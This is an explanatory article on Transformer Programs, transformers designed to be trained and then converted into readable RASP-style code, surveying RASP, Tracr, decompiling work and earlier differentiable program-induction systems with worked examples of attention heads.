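# Transformers trained to be converted into readable programs

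## Background: transformers, RASP and the problem of decompiling

A transformer is a type of neural network that processes sequences such as text, and most current AI assistants, including ChatGPT and Claude, are built on one. A transformer's weights, a large set of learned numbers, determine what it does, but nobody can tell what procedure they carry out just by looking at them. One response is to build transformers in which every choice is discrete, so that the trained network can be automatically rewritten as ordinary code that gives the same answers. *Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) introduced the best-known design of this kind, the Transformer Program. It builds on RASP, a small programming language whose operations match the parts of a transformer, and Tracr, a compiler that turns RASP programs into working transformers.

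### What a transformer computes

A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary. In a language model the tokens are words or pieces of words; in the examples below they are single letters. The simplest way to turn a token into numbers is a one-hot vector, a list with one entry for each item in the vocabulary, where the token's own entry is 1 and all the others are 0. With a vocabulary of a, b, c and d, the letter c becomes (0, 0, 1, 0). Multiplying a one-hot vector by a learned matrix picks out one row of the matrix. That row is the token's embedding, a list of real numbers that is usually much shorter than the vocabulary. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the transformer, used embeddings of 512 numbers for a vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens. It added a second vector to each embedding to mark the token's position, since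 the network otherwise has no information about order.

Each position in the sequence then has its own vector, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward network.

Attention moves information between positions. Its basic unit is the attention head, and a layer usually has several heads working side by side. At every position a head multiplies the vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It then takes the dot product of one position's query with the key at every position, which gives a score for each pair. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the head outputs the average of the values under those weights. With all the queries, keys and values packed into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the calculation is

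$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V,$$

where $d_k$ is the length of each query and key. The softmax term is a square table. Each row belongs to a position that is reading, and each column to a position it might read from. This table is the attention pattern, and it is the part of a transformer that RASP imitates most directly.

The feed-forward layer, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector $x$ by a matrix, replaces negative numbers with zero, and multiplies by a second matrix: $\max(0,\,xW_1+b_1)\,W_2+b_2$, where $b_1$ and $b_2$ are learned constants.

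Neither part overwrites the vector it works on. Each adds its output to it:

$$h' = h + \mathrm{Attn}(h), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = h' + \mathrm{MLP}(h').$$

The vector at any depth is therefore the original embedding plus everything the modules have added so far. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) writes out this sum, which researchers call the residual stream. Each module reads from it through one matrix and writes to it through another, so it serves as a memory that carries results from earlier layers to later ones. Standard transformers also rescale the vector around each module. This step, called layer normalization, complicates the algebra, and many formal descriptions leave it out. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector at each position into a score for every possible answer.

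### Why trained weights are hard to read

Training sets the weights by gradient descent, which nudges every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, many thousands of times. This process does not favor keeping each kind of information in one place. Friedman and colleagues point out that different attention heads may write to the same part of the residual stream, which makes it difficult to follow information from one module to the next. The stream's individual coordinates also have no special meaning, because one could rotate the whole space, adjust the matrices that read from it and write to it, and get the same outputs.

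A further difficulty is that features can share directions. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as that a passage mentions a dog. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to one another, but for many more that are nearly at right angles. A layer can use these to represent far more than $n$ features. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) and most of the field call this superposition. Small artificial networks definitely do this, but Barez and colleagues still class it as a hypothesis for large language models. Single neurons in such models often respond to several unrelated concepts, but this can also happen in a network with neurons to spare. In either case, someone reading the weights cannot assume that each number has a single meaning.

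### RASP: a language shaped like a transformer

Older recurrent networks had a natural counterpart in the finite state machine, an abstract model simple enough to reason with. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, set out to give transformers something similar. The result was RASP, the Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language. A RASP program starts from two sequences, the input tokens and their indices (0, 1, 2 and so on). Everything it computes from them is either another sequence of the same length or a square table with a row and a column for each position. Four operations do the work:

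- Element-wise operations compute a new value at each position from values already at that position, for example `indices + 1`. They correspond to the MLP.
- `select` takes a sequence of keys, a sequence of queries and a predicate, which is a yes-or-no test such as "equals" or "less than". It returns a table of 0s and 1s, with a 1 wherever the key for that column and the query for that row pass the test. This corresponds to the attention pattern.
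- `aggregate` takes such a table and a sequence of values. For each row it averages the values in the selected columns, or simply copies the value if the row selects only one. This corresponds to the averaging step in an attention head.
- `selector_width` counts the 1s in each row. If a table marks, for every letter of "hello", the positions that hold the same letter, the counts are 1, 1, 2, 2, 1. Weiss and colleagues define this operation in terms of the other three.

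The language also leaves out things that a transformer cannot do. It has no loops that run longer on longer inputs, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. `select` has to decide about each pair of positions separately.

A program that reverses a string uses most of this in three lines:

```
opposite = length - indices - 1
flip     = select(indices, opposite, ==)
reverse  = aggregate(flip, tokens)
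```

Take the input "stop". The indices are 0, 1, 2, 3 and the length is 4 at every position, so `opposite` comes out as 3, 2, 1, 0. The second line uses the indices as keys and `opposite` as queries, and puts a 1 where the two are equal:

| | key 0 (s) | key 1 (t) | key 2 (o) | key 3 (p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **position 0, query 3** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **position 1, query 2** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
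| **position 2, query 1** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **position 3, query 0** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third line goes through the table row by row and copies the token above each 1. The rows give p, o, t and s in order, so the output is "pots".

The length must also be computed, because no single position holds it at the start. In RASP, every position attends equally to all four positions and averages a sequence that is 1 at position 0 and 0 elsewhere. The average is 1/4, and an element-wise operation inverts it to 4. Reversal therefore takes two attention steps with some arithmetic between them, and Weiss and colleagues conclude that two layers with one head each are enough.

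They checked this by training ordinary transformers of that size on strings of up to 100 tokens. The best of four reached 99.99% accuracy, while networks with only one layer averaged 23.1%. In the two-layer network they inspected, the second head had learned the same pattern as `flip`. The first head favoured the last position instead of spreading its attention evenly, as the RASP program does to find the length. This makes sense because the last index is always one less than the length. A trained network can thus give nearly perfect answers by a different procedure from the one its designers wrote down.

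### Tracr: from program to weights

Compiling a program here means turning it into transformer weights. Weiss and colleagues worked out only how many layers and heads a program needs, not the weights. In *Tracr*, Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) built a compiler that produces the weights. They wanted networks whose inner workings were known in advance, so that researchers could test interpretability tools against a right answer.

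Tracr first represents the program as a graph of operations and lists every value that each operation could output, which is a finite list because the vocabulary and maximum input length are finite. Tracr then translates the operations one at a time, turning element-wise operations into MLPs and each pair of `select` and `aggregate` into an attention head. It assigns these to layers so that each comes after whatever it depends on. Finally, it lays out the residual stream and fills in the weight matrices.

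Each variable has its own coordinates, which no other variable uses at any layer. A categorical variable, which takes one of a fixed number of values, is stored as a one-hot vector with one coordinate per value. A numerical variable has a single coordinate. An MLP that maps categorical variables to categorical variables works as a lookup table, with an output for each possible input.

One example program computes, at each position, the fraction of letters so far that are x. On "xacx" it gives 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. The compiled network has a residual stream of 14 coordinates. Twelve hold the input, one records whether the current letter is x, and one holds the answer. Anyone who knows what each coordinate holds can follow the calculation by watching the numbers change from layer to layer.

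The attention heads need two adjustments. Softmax never produces an exact zero, so Tracr multiplies the scores by a large factor (100 by default) so that the selected positions share practically all the weight. The weights must also add up to one, but a row in a RASP table may contain no 1, so Tracr puts a beginning-of-sequence token in front of every input and sends attention there when nothing else matches.

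Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that RASP programs give definite outputs while a language model gives probabilities, and that parts of real models only make some next word a little more or less likely. They think nobody is likely to ever compile a full language model this way.

### The reverse direction

Decompiling a transformer means turning it into a program. This is at least partly feasible for networks compiled by Tracr. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) generated about 533,000 random RASP programs with their compiled weights, and trained another transformer to predict the program from the weights. On 1,000 new programs, this decompiler reproduced the original exactly in 26% of cases and produced a program with the same input-output behaviour in 73%. The conditions were favourable because the programs had only 5 to 12 lines and compiled weights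 are mostly zeros in a regular arrangement, whereas Thurnherr and Riesen note that weights from gradient descent are dense and unstructured. The decompiler was also about a thousand times larger than the networks it could decompile.

An experiment by Lindner and colleagues illustrates how easily the tidy arrangement is lost. They took compiled networks and squeezed the residual stream into fewer dimensions with a single learned matrix, leaving the other weights unchanged. The network that computes the fraction of x's did essentially as well with only about 6 dimensions instead of 14. When they squeezed it to 8 dimensions, the coordinates for position ended up in overlapping directions, a small case of superposition. A sorting network kept nearly perfect accuracy, but the cosine similarity between its layer outputs and those of the original averaged only about 0.8, where 1 would mean the same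 direction. It seemed to have replaced the one-hot code for each token's destination with a single number, so the original RASP program no longer described the network exactly.

Networks can give correct answers to the same task while running different programs. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, wrote six different RASP programs for deciding whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. Some sort the numbers first, and others look for duplicates by counting. They then generated 100 networks for each program, with different layouts and weights. All 600 networks got at least 96% of cases right. It would be very hard to tell the programs apart from the answers alone, and anyone examining the weights would face 100 versions of each program.

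In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) proved that transformers in the style of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, can be translated exactly into a dialect of RASP they designed for the purpose, provided that layer normalization acts as a linear operation. But the program grows exponentially with the number of layers, because every path through the residual stream becomes a separate variable, so the hard part is getting a program that a person could read.

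Friedman and colleagues see no clear way to map an arbitrary transformer to a RASP program, so before training they restrict the network to forms that each correspond to a program. Each variable keeps its own coordinates, as in Tracr, and each module follows an explicit rule. In a talk on the method, they used string reversal to compare compiling with decompiling. A compiler turns three lines like those above into a network, and their decompiler should turn a trained network into three such lines. Training on examples selects the program from all those the restricted network can represent, so no person writes it.

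However, gradient descent is poorly suited to discrete choices because it works by small changes, and there is no small change between reading the token at a position and reading its index. The usual remedy is continuous relaxation, which replaces each discrete choice during training with a weighted mixture of the options, so that gradient descent can gradually shift weight from one option to another. After training, Friedman and colleagues fix each choice at its most probable option and convert the resulting discrete network into Python.

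## Earlier networks that learn programs by gradient descent

Researchers trained networks to learn programs well before Transformer Programs appeared. They called this program induction, a name that covers two kinds of network. Networks of the first kind behave like programs by moving pointers, writing to a memory and calling subroutines, but the rules for doing so stay in the weights. In the second kind, the parameters encode a relaxed program, with a probability for every instruction that could fill each position. Once training has settled these probabilities, anyone can read off an ordinary program. *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data* (Evans and Grefenstette, 2017) describes this as the difference between an implicit procedure and explicit rules, and Transformer Programs belong to the explicit kind.

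### Neural Programmer-Interpreters: readable steps, hidden rules

Reed and de Freitas (2015), in *Neural Programmer-Interpreters*, built a network that looks much like a program from the outside. Its core is an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries a memory vector from one step to the next. A separate table holds one learned vector for each program, such as ADD or BUBBLESORT. At every step the LSTM receives the current program's vector, that program's arguments, and what the environment shows at the current pointer positions. It outputs the probability that the program has finished, a key that selects the next program to call, and the arguments for that call. When a program ends, control returns to its caller.

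Addition uses a scratch pad with four rows, two for the input numbers, one for the carries and one for the answer. To add 96 and 125, ADD calls ADD1, which adds a single column. Since 6 + 5 = 11, ADD1 writes a 1 in the answer row and calls CARRY, which writes a 1 in the carry row one column to the left. LSHIFT then moves all four pointers left, and ADD calls ADD1 again.

Reed and de Freitas taught the network this procedure rather than leaving it to discover the procedure itself. They trained it on execution traces, which record every call, with its arguments, that the correct procedure makes on an example. With such detailed supervision, a few examples are enough. On arrays of 20 numbers, the network sorted almost perfectly after 8 traces, while an ordinary sequence-to-sequence LSTM needed more than 250 examples. After training on sums of up to 20 digits, the network added 3,000-digit numbers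 without error. A single network also learned 21 subprograms for addition, sorting and turning pictures of cars to a given viewpoint.

A person can follow what such a network does, because each call has a name, but cannot see the rule that produces the calls. After training on arrays of up to 20 numbers, the network could sort longer ones, but at a length of about 60 its pointers began to sweep across the array the wrong number of times. Bubble sort written as code has no such limit, and a log of correct calls on short arrays would not reveal the network's limit. In *TerpreT*, Gaunt, Kushman and colleagues (2016) made the same complaint about this whole family of networks, writing that one can understand the learned program only by watching it run on particular inputs.

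Recent work still builds on this approach. In *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (2026), a program is a string of discrete symbols, but a neural network executes them, so the meaning of each symbol is again in that network's weights.

### TerpreT: a program made of probabilities

TerpreT is a language for describing an interpreter that runs unknown source code. The task is to find source code that turns the given inputs into the given outputs. In a toy example from Gaunt and colleagues, the interpreter writes a row of bits, using the previous two bits to look up each new one in a table with four entries. The table is the source code, and there are 16 possible tables.

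To allow gradient descent, TerpreT gives each entry a probability of being 1. Suppose the row starts with 0, 1. The third bit is the entry for (0, 1), so if that entry has probability 0.7 of being 1, so does the third bit. The fourth bit is then the entry for (1, 0) with probability 0.3 and the entry for (1, 1) with probability 0.7. If those two entries are 1 with probabilities 0.2 and 0.9, the fourth bit is 1 with probability 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.69. If the training example has a 1 there, the loss is −log 0.69, and gradient descent adjusts all three entries' probabilities to reduce it. If the loss reaches zero and every entry's probability is 0 or 1, the table is an ordinary program.

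The same calculation works for any operation $f$ with several inputs. The probability that its output is $y$ is

$$\mu_Y(y)=\sum_{x\,:\,f(x)=y}\;\prod_i \mu_i(x_i),$$

where $\mu_i(x_i)$ is the probability that input $i$ has the value $x_i$. Multiplying the probabilities treats the inputs as independent. In a real run they often depend on one another, so the relaxed program is only an approximation until the probabilities reach 0 or 1.

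TerpreT separates the description of a problem from the search for a solution, so Gaunt and colleagues could try four solvers on the same twelve tasks. The solvers were gradient descent, integer linear programming, the constraint solver Z3, and Sketch, which fills holes in partly written programs. The tasks covered Turing machines, Boolean circuits and two simple models of computer code. The table below shows half of the tasks. It gives the share of random starts that succeeded with the best settings found for gradient descent, and the time to a solution for the other solvers.

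| Task | Gradient descent | Linear programming | Z3 | Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing machine: invert bits | 100% | 0.6 s | 0.7 s | 3.1 s |
| Turing machine: subtract 1 in binary | 25% | 192 s | 1.6 s | 3.3 s |
| Circuit: full adder | none | 38 s | 1.9 s | 3.5 s |
| Circuit: 2-bit adder | none | 13,077 s | 174 s | 355 s |
| Code with branches: look up an array element | 50% | 98 s | 14 s | 4.3 s |
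| Code with branches: find the *k*th item of a linked list | none | none | none | 5,493 s |

Sketch solved all twelve tasks within the four-hour limit. Linear programming and Z3 solved eight each, and gradient descent solved six. Gradient descent had far more attempts. On most tasks it ran with 120 settings and 20 random starts for each, while every other solver ran once. On the full adder, a circuit that adds two bits and a carry, all 2,400 gradient descent runs failed. When Gaunt and colleagues trained five times longer, three of them succeeded.

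To find out why, they studied a problem that is trivial for a person. Several bits are arranged in a ring, one of them is known to be 0, and each bit must equal its neighbors, so all of them must be 0. But gradient descent starts every unknown bit at a random probability, and it can end up with a run of 0s next to a run of 1s. The bit on the border then has probability one half. Its two neighbors push it equally hard in opposite directions, so the gradient is zero and no small change improves the wrong answer.

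Gaunt and colleagues proved that the number of these dead ends, or local optima, grows exponentially with the number of bits. Plain gradient descent often got stuck in them. It found the answer from all 100 random starts with 4 bits, but from only 53 with 8 bits, 14 with 16 and none with 32. Adding random noise to the gradients and tuning carefully helped on rings of up to 64 bits, but no setting they tried worked at 128.

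The search was easier with more gates and wires than the task needed. When the task was to build a NAND gate from two gates and two wires, 36% of the starts succeeded, and with three of each, 60% did. But a solution may then contain parts that do nothing, which someone has to remove to make the program as short as possible.

These results are a strong argument against gradient descent for small problems with clean examples. The main advantage of gradient descent is that it can train the relaxed program together with an ordinary neural network connected to it, such as one that processes images or text.

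### Differentiable Forth: a program with gaps

In *Programming with a Differentiable Forth Interpreter*, Bošnjak, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2016) let programmers write the parts of a procedure they know in Forth, a language that keeps its working values on a stack. Small neural networks learn the missing details. In one version of bubble sort, the programmer writes the loops and recursion, and the network learns only whether to swap the top two numbers on the stack.

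They relax the machine that runs the code. A normal computer has a program counter that points to one instruction, but here the counter is a set of weights over all the instructions. At each step the machine carries out every instruction, and the next state is the weighted average of the results. The contents of the stack are mixtures too. This lets the error in the final answer propagate back through the whole run to the gaps, so training needs only inputs and outputs, not execution traces.

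Most of the program is readable from the start because a person wrote it. In the sorting example, the learned part chooses between two named instructions, but the rule for choosing is a neural network. Recovering that rule as code would require listing the network's output for every possible pair of numbers.

After training on lists of two or three numbers, this version sorted lists of 64 perfectly. When trained on lists of four, its accuracy on the same test fell to about 21%, because sorting four numbers takes 120 machine states and training became unstable when the gradient had to pass through all of them. Addition needs fewer steps and was easier to learn. Bošnjak and colleagues also attached the machine to a network that reads text. Together they solved 96% of a set of short arithmetic word problems, compared with 95% for a sequence-to-sequence network trained on the same data.

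### Differentiable inductive logic programming: learning rules

Inductive logic programming looks for logical rules that fit a set of true and false examples. Conventional systems fail if even one example has the wrong label. Evans and Grefenstette made the search differentiable so that it could tolerate errors. Given the numbers 0 to 10, the fact that 0 is zero, and the successor relation (1 follows 0, 2 follows 1), their system learned these rules for even numbers, with its own labels replaced here by clearer ones:

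```
even(X)      <-  zero(X)
even(X)      <-  even(Y), helper(Y, X)
helper(X, Y) <-  succ(X, Z), succ(Z, Y)
```

The arrow means "if". Zero is even, and so is any number that `helper` links to an even number. `helper` links each number to the one two above it. The system had to invent `helper` because it was not in the input.

Before training, a person supplies a template that limits the shape of the rules, for example how many helper relations they can use. The system generates every rule that fits the template. Each relation has two rules, so every possible pair of rules gets a weight, and softmax turns the weights into probabilities. Statements such as "4 is even" have truth values between 0 and 1. At each step the system applies all the pairs of rules to the current statements, multiplies truth values where a rule has two conditions, and averages the conclusions, weighted by the probabilities.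 After a fixed number of steps it compares the results with the labels. To recover the program, Evans and Grefenstette print every rule whose probability is above 0.1. On tasks with clean data, a run that avoids local optima puts all the probability on one pair for each relation.

The system was tested on 20 small tasks involving arithmetic, lists, family relations and graphs, with 200 random starts each. It solved eleven of them in every run, but learned to recognize multiples of 3 in only 10% of runs. Repeating the training and keeping the run with the lowest training error can make up for this low rate, because the rules contain no specific numbers and so cannot simply memorize the examples. With 10% of the labels flipped, the system still found a perfect answer on five of the six tasks tested.

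Memory was the main limit. With 100 candidates for each of two rules, the system had to weigh 10,000 pairs, and a version that used less memory by keeping separate weights for each rule worked much worse. The system could therefore handle relations between at most two things. *ANDRE* (Sharifi, Wei and Fallah, 2026) has since removed the templates and recovers correct rules from noisy data more reliably than earlier differentiable systems.

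Explicit rules can still be hard to follow. Evans and Grefenstette connected their system to a network that recognizes handwritten digits and trained the system to determine whether the left digit was smaller than the right one. One run produced a definition of "less than" close to a textbook's. Another produced correct rules, but it takes some effort to see why they work. They count upward from the left digit and check whether the right digit is among the numbers reached.

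### Logic gate networks: the same idea with millions of parts

The programs described above had a handful of rules or instructions. Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, applied the same kind of relaxation to circuits with millions of logic gates. They wanted networks that run fast, and logic gates take very little computation.

Each node in the network takes two bits and returns one. There are exactly 16 functions of this kind, including AND, OR and XOR (which returns 1 if the inputs differ). During training, bits become numbers between 0 and 1, and each gate becomes a formula for the probability that its output is 1. For inputs $a$ and $b$, AND becomes $ab$, OR becomes $a+b-ab$ and XOR becomes $a+b-2ab$. A node holds a probability $p_i$ for each gate $f_i$ and outputs the mixture

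$$a'=\sum_{i=0}^{15} p_i\, f_i(a,b).$$

With inputs 0.9 and 0.8, AND gives 0.72, OR gives 0.98 and XOR gives 0.26. A node that is 70% AND, 20% OR and 10% XOR outputs 0.726. After training, each node keeps only its most probable gate, which is AND in this example, and every input is either 0 or 1. The wiring between nodes is random and never changes. Each class has its own group of output nodes, and the network classifies an image by picking the class whose group outputs the most 1s.

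Fixing the gates changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, because most nodes had already converged to one gate. The resulting circuits classified over a million digits a second on one processor core, with more than 97.5% accuracy. Random wiring suited photographs poorly, though, and the networks reached only 62% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small color images in ten classes.

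They also worked well only up to six layers. A node that starts with random probabilities for 16 gates outputs something close to 0.5 whatever its inputs are, so little of the signal remains after a few layers. In *Convolutional Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2024), Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues instead started every node with about 90% probability on the gate that passes its first input through unchanged. They also reused small trees of gates across the whole image, as image-recognition networks do with their filters. A network with 61 million gates in 23 layers, 15 of them trainable, raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 86.29%.

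Later work has broadened the range of tasks, but depth is still a problem. *From MNIST to ImageNet* (2025) extended the tests to up to 2,000 classes, whereas most earlier tests had at most ten. In *Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, Rüttgers, Aczel and colleagues (2025) found that extra layers still reduced accuracy, and attributed this to the use of 16 separate weights for each node. Their version needs a quarter as many weights and converges in 8.5 times fewer training steps, with similar accuracy on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. *On the Depth Scalability of Logic Gate Networks* (2026) proposes wiring that gives every gate direct access to the original input. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) lists other variants, which also learn the wiring or process sequences and time series.

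Logic gate networks are the best evidence that this kind of relaxation can scale. They also show that a complete program may not help a reader understand the network. A listing of all 61 million gates in the CIFAR-10 network would describe exactly what it computes, but nobody could learn from it how the network tells a cat from a dog.

### What transformer-based designs kept and changed

Rafiuddin and Khan (2026), in *Emergent Discrete Controller Modules for Symbolic Planning in Transformers*, bring these ideas into a transformer by adding a small program-like controller to every second layer. The controller has eight registers and at each step chooses whether to assign a value, add, compare, branch or do nothing. During training it uses a mixture of these operations, weighted by Gumbel-Softmax, a noisy form of softmax. After training on lists of up to 80 numbers, the model sorted lists of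 320 with over 90% accuracy, while a standard transformer reached 35–45%. The controller produces a readable log of its operations. But the attention heads and feed-forward layers around it are ordinary ones, so the log, like the calls of a Neural Programmer-Interpreter, covers only part of the computation.

Transformer Programs constrain the whole network instead. Like the explicit methods, they use continuous relaxation, so their training can get stuck in a local optimum.

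The biggest difference between these earlier systems and transformers is the kind of program they learn. TerpreT and differentiable Forth imitate a computer that runs one instruction at a time, so a longer task means a longer chain of steps for the gradient to pass through. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which keeps that chain short but rules out loops, which RASP also lacks. A Forth program can learn to sort from lists of three numbers and then sort lists of 64, because a person has already written a loop that runs as long as necessary.

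Transformer Programs also need less help from people. They are trained only on inputs and correct outputs, without execution traces, partly written code or rule templates, although a designer still chooses the number of layers, heads and variables. Training determines which variables each module reads, whereas the original logic gate networks used random wiring between anonymous bits. Each variable in a Transformer Program has a name and a fixed list of possible values.

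## How the network is constrained: variables, attention rules and lookup tables

The simplest Transformer Program consists only of attention heads that work on categorical variables. Friedman and colleagues then add heads that count, feed-forward layers, and an encoding for large vocabularies. After training, only the final classifier still uses real-valued weights.

### Reading and writing variables

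All categorical variables in a model have the same cardinality $k$. The residual stream at each position holds $m$ of these variables side by side, each as a one-hot vector with $k$ entries. The input has two variables, the token and its position. With $k=3$, the second token of the vocabulary at the third position is represented as (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1), where the first three entries encode the token and the last three encode the position.

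An ordinary attention head multiplies this vector by matrices that can mix all its coordinates. In a Transformer Program, each of those matrices has to copy out a single variable. A gate, which is a one-hot vector $\pi$ with one entry per variable, determines which variable that is:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}\pi_1 I_k\\ \vdots\\ \pi_m I_k\end{pmatrix},\qquad \pi_i\in\{0,1\},\qquad \sum_{i=1}^{m}\pi_i=1.$$

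Here $I_k$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector of length $k$ unchanged. The gate multiplies every block except one by 0. In the example, the gate (0, 1) turns the six numbers into (0, 0, 1), which is the position. Each head has three gates, $\pi_Q$, $\pi_K$ and $\pi_V$, for its query, key and value. The gates are the same at every position and for every input, so anyone can list the variables a head depends on.

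Each module appends its output to the stream as a new variable. If a layer consists of a single head $h$, then

$$x_{\ell}=[\,x_{\ell-1};\;h(x_{\ell-1})\,].$$

This is the same as giving each variable its own coordinates from the start, filling them with zeros, and adding the output there. Nothing ever overwrites a variable, so later layers can still read the original token. In a model with only categorical attention, $L$ layers and $H$ heads per layer, the final width is

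$$(2+L\cdot H)\cdot k.$$

The gates and the rules inside the modules restrict what a Transformer Program can compute, but appending outputs does not by itself. *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (2024) shows that a transformer that also appends its heads' outputs is equivalent to an ordinary attention-only transformer that reads from left to right, as long as the width can grow with depth. Its heads copy the whole vector at the positions they read, so with one head per layer the width doubles at each layer, for example from 20 to 40 to 80. A head in a Transformer Program copies only one variable, so with $k=10$ the width goes from 20 to 30 to 40.

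### Categorical attention

A categorical attention head compares the query variable at each position with the key variable at every position. Its predicate is a $k\times k$ matrix of 0s and 1s with exactly one 1 in each row. The rows stand for query values and the columns for key values, so each query value matches exactly one key value. Friedman and colleagues call this a one-to-one mapping, but the constraint applies only to rows, and several query values can share a key value. The scores for all pairs of positions are

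$$S=(xW_Q)\,W_{\text{predicate}}\,(xW_K)^\top .$$

Because the variables are one-hot, this calculation only looks up entries in the predicate. $S_{i,j}$ is 1 if the key value at position $j$ is the one the predicate assigns to the query value at position $i$, and 0 otherwise. $S$ is therefore the table that `select` produces in RASP, with a learned rule in place of "equals" or "less than".

The output has to be categorical too, which rules out averaging. The average of (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) is (0.5, 0.5, 0), which is not a value of any categorical variable. Friedman and colleagues therefore use hard attention, a restriction they take from Tracr. Each position reads from exactly one other position, or occasionally from itself:

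$$A_i=\text{One-hot}\Big(\arg\max_j S_{i,j}\Big).$$

A row of $S$ may contain no 1 at all, or several. If nothing matches, the head reads from the first token, which is always a special start token. To arrange this, Friedman and colleagues adjust the first column:

$$\bar S_{i,1}=S_{i,1}+\Big(1-\max_j S_{i,j}\Big).$$

If the row contains no match, the start token gets a score of 1. Otherwise, the maximum is already 1 and nothing changes.

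If several positions match, the head reads from the nearest one. The model does this by multiplying each score by a factor $b_{i-j}$ that depends on the distance. In most of the experiments, the factor is 1 for neighboring positions and falls to $1/N$ at distance $N$, the length of the sequence. A position's match with itself also has a factor of $1/N$, so a position reads from itself only if no other position matches.

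Three gates and one predicate define a head. With $m$ variables, training chooses among $m^3$ gate settings and $k^k$ predicates.

### A worked example: learning from the input

Friedman and colleagues illustrate these parts with a small in-context learning task, where the model must use information in the input that it could not have memorized during training. Each sequence alternates letters and numbers, and each letter is always followed by the same number, chosen at random for that sequence. At each letter, the model must output the number that followed the same letter earlier, or "unknown" if the letter is new. For the input a1b2b2a, the answer at the final a is 1.

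The model has two layers with one head each and no feed-forward layers. The vocabulary has four letters, four numbers, a start token and a padding token, and sequences have up to ten positions, so $k=10$. A causal mask lets each position read only from itself and earlier positions. Without the mask, the first b in a1b2b2a could read the 2 right after it, although the correct answer is "unknown". Friedman and colleagues trained five models on this task and kept the one with the lowest test loss, which got every held-out example right.

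Training settled on these choices:

| | Query | Key | Value | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Head 1** | position | position | token | match each position with the one before it |
| **Head 2** | token | output of head 1 | token | match each letter with the same letter |

Head 1's gates select between two variables, token and position. Its query and key gates are both (0, 1), and its value gate is (1, 0). Head 2's gates can also select the output of head 1, which head 2 uses as its key, so its key gate is (0, 0, 1). Its query and value gates are both (1, 0, 0).

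The next table follows both heads through a1b2b2a. The start token occupies position 0.

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Token** | start | a | 1 | b | 2 | b | 2 | a |
| **Head 1 reads from position** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| **Head 1 writes** | start | start | a | 1 | b | 2 | b | 2 |
| **Key value that head 2 needs** | padding | a | padding | b | padding | b | padding | a |
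| **Head 2 reads from position** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| **Head 2 writes** | start | start | start | start | start | 2 | start | 1 |

After the first layer, every position also holds the token that came before it. For example, the 1 at position 2 now holds an a as well. In the second layer, head 2 matches the final a with a position where head 1 wrote an a. Only position 2 qualifies, so head 2 copies the 1 there. In the same way, it matches the second b, at position 5, with position 4 and copies the 2. The first a and the first b have no match, so head 2 falls back on the start token, which the classifier can translate into "unknown". Numbers need no answer. Their rule matches them with padding, which head 1 never writes here, so head 2 falls back on the start token for them too.

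This pair of heads is an induction head, a mechanism that interpretability researchers had already described in ordinary transformers. It finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that came next. It takes two layers because a single head that matches letters directly would find the earlier a but copy the a itself instead of the number after it.

The learned rule for head 1 has two odd entries, which match position 0 with position 7 and position 9 with position 0. The first is harmless because the mask prevents position 0 from reading position 7, so position 0 attends to itself instead. Position 9 is always the last letter in a full-length sequence. Whether head 1 writes the start token or the preceding number there, head 2 finds no letter at that position and copies the same thing. This may be why training left the entry uncorrected.

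Head 1 has $2^3\times 10^{10}$ possible settings and head 2 has $3^3\times 10^{10}$, so even this small model has about $2\times 10^{22}$ combinations before counting the classifier.

In *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*, Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) write a symbolic program by hand for a harder version of such tasks and compile it into a transformer with discrete attention. Given one example of how to rearrange a string of meaningless symbols, the transformer can rearrange a new string in the same way. This shows that discrete attention can support quite general in-context learning, but not that gradient descent would find such a solution.

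### Numerical attention: counting matches

Categorical attention is poorly suited to counting because each position reads from only one other position. Friedman and colleagues therefore add numerical variables, which are whole numbers that take up one coordinate each. The input has only one numerical variable, `ones`, which equals 1 at every position.

A numerical attention head has a categorical query, a categorical key and the same kind of predicate as before, but its value is a numerical variable. It adds up that variable over all the matching positions:

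$$\text{output}_i=\sum_{j=1}^{N}S_{i,j}\,\text{var}[j].$$

If the value is `ones`, the head outputs the number of matches, like `selector_width` in RASP. If nothing matches, it outputs 0, so it needs no default. If the predicate matches each symbol with itself, the head counts how often each symbol occurs. For the input 0112, it outputs 1, 2, 2, 1.

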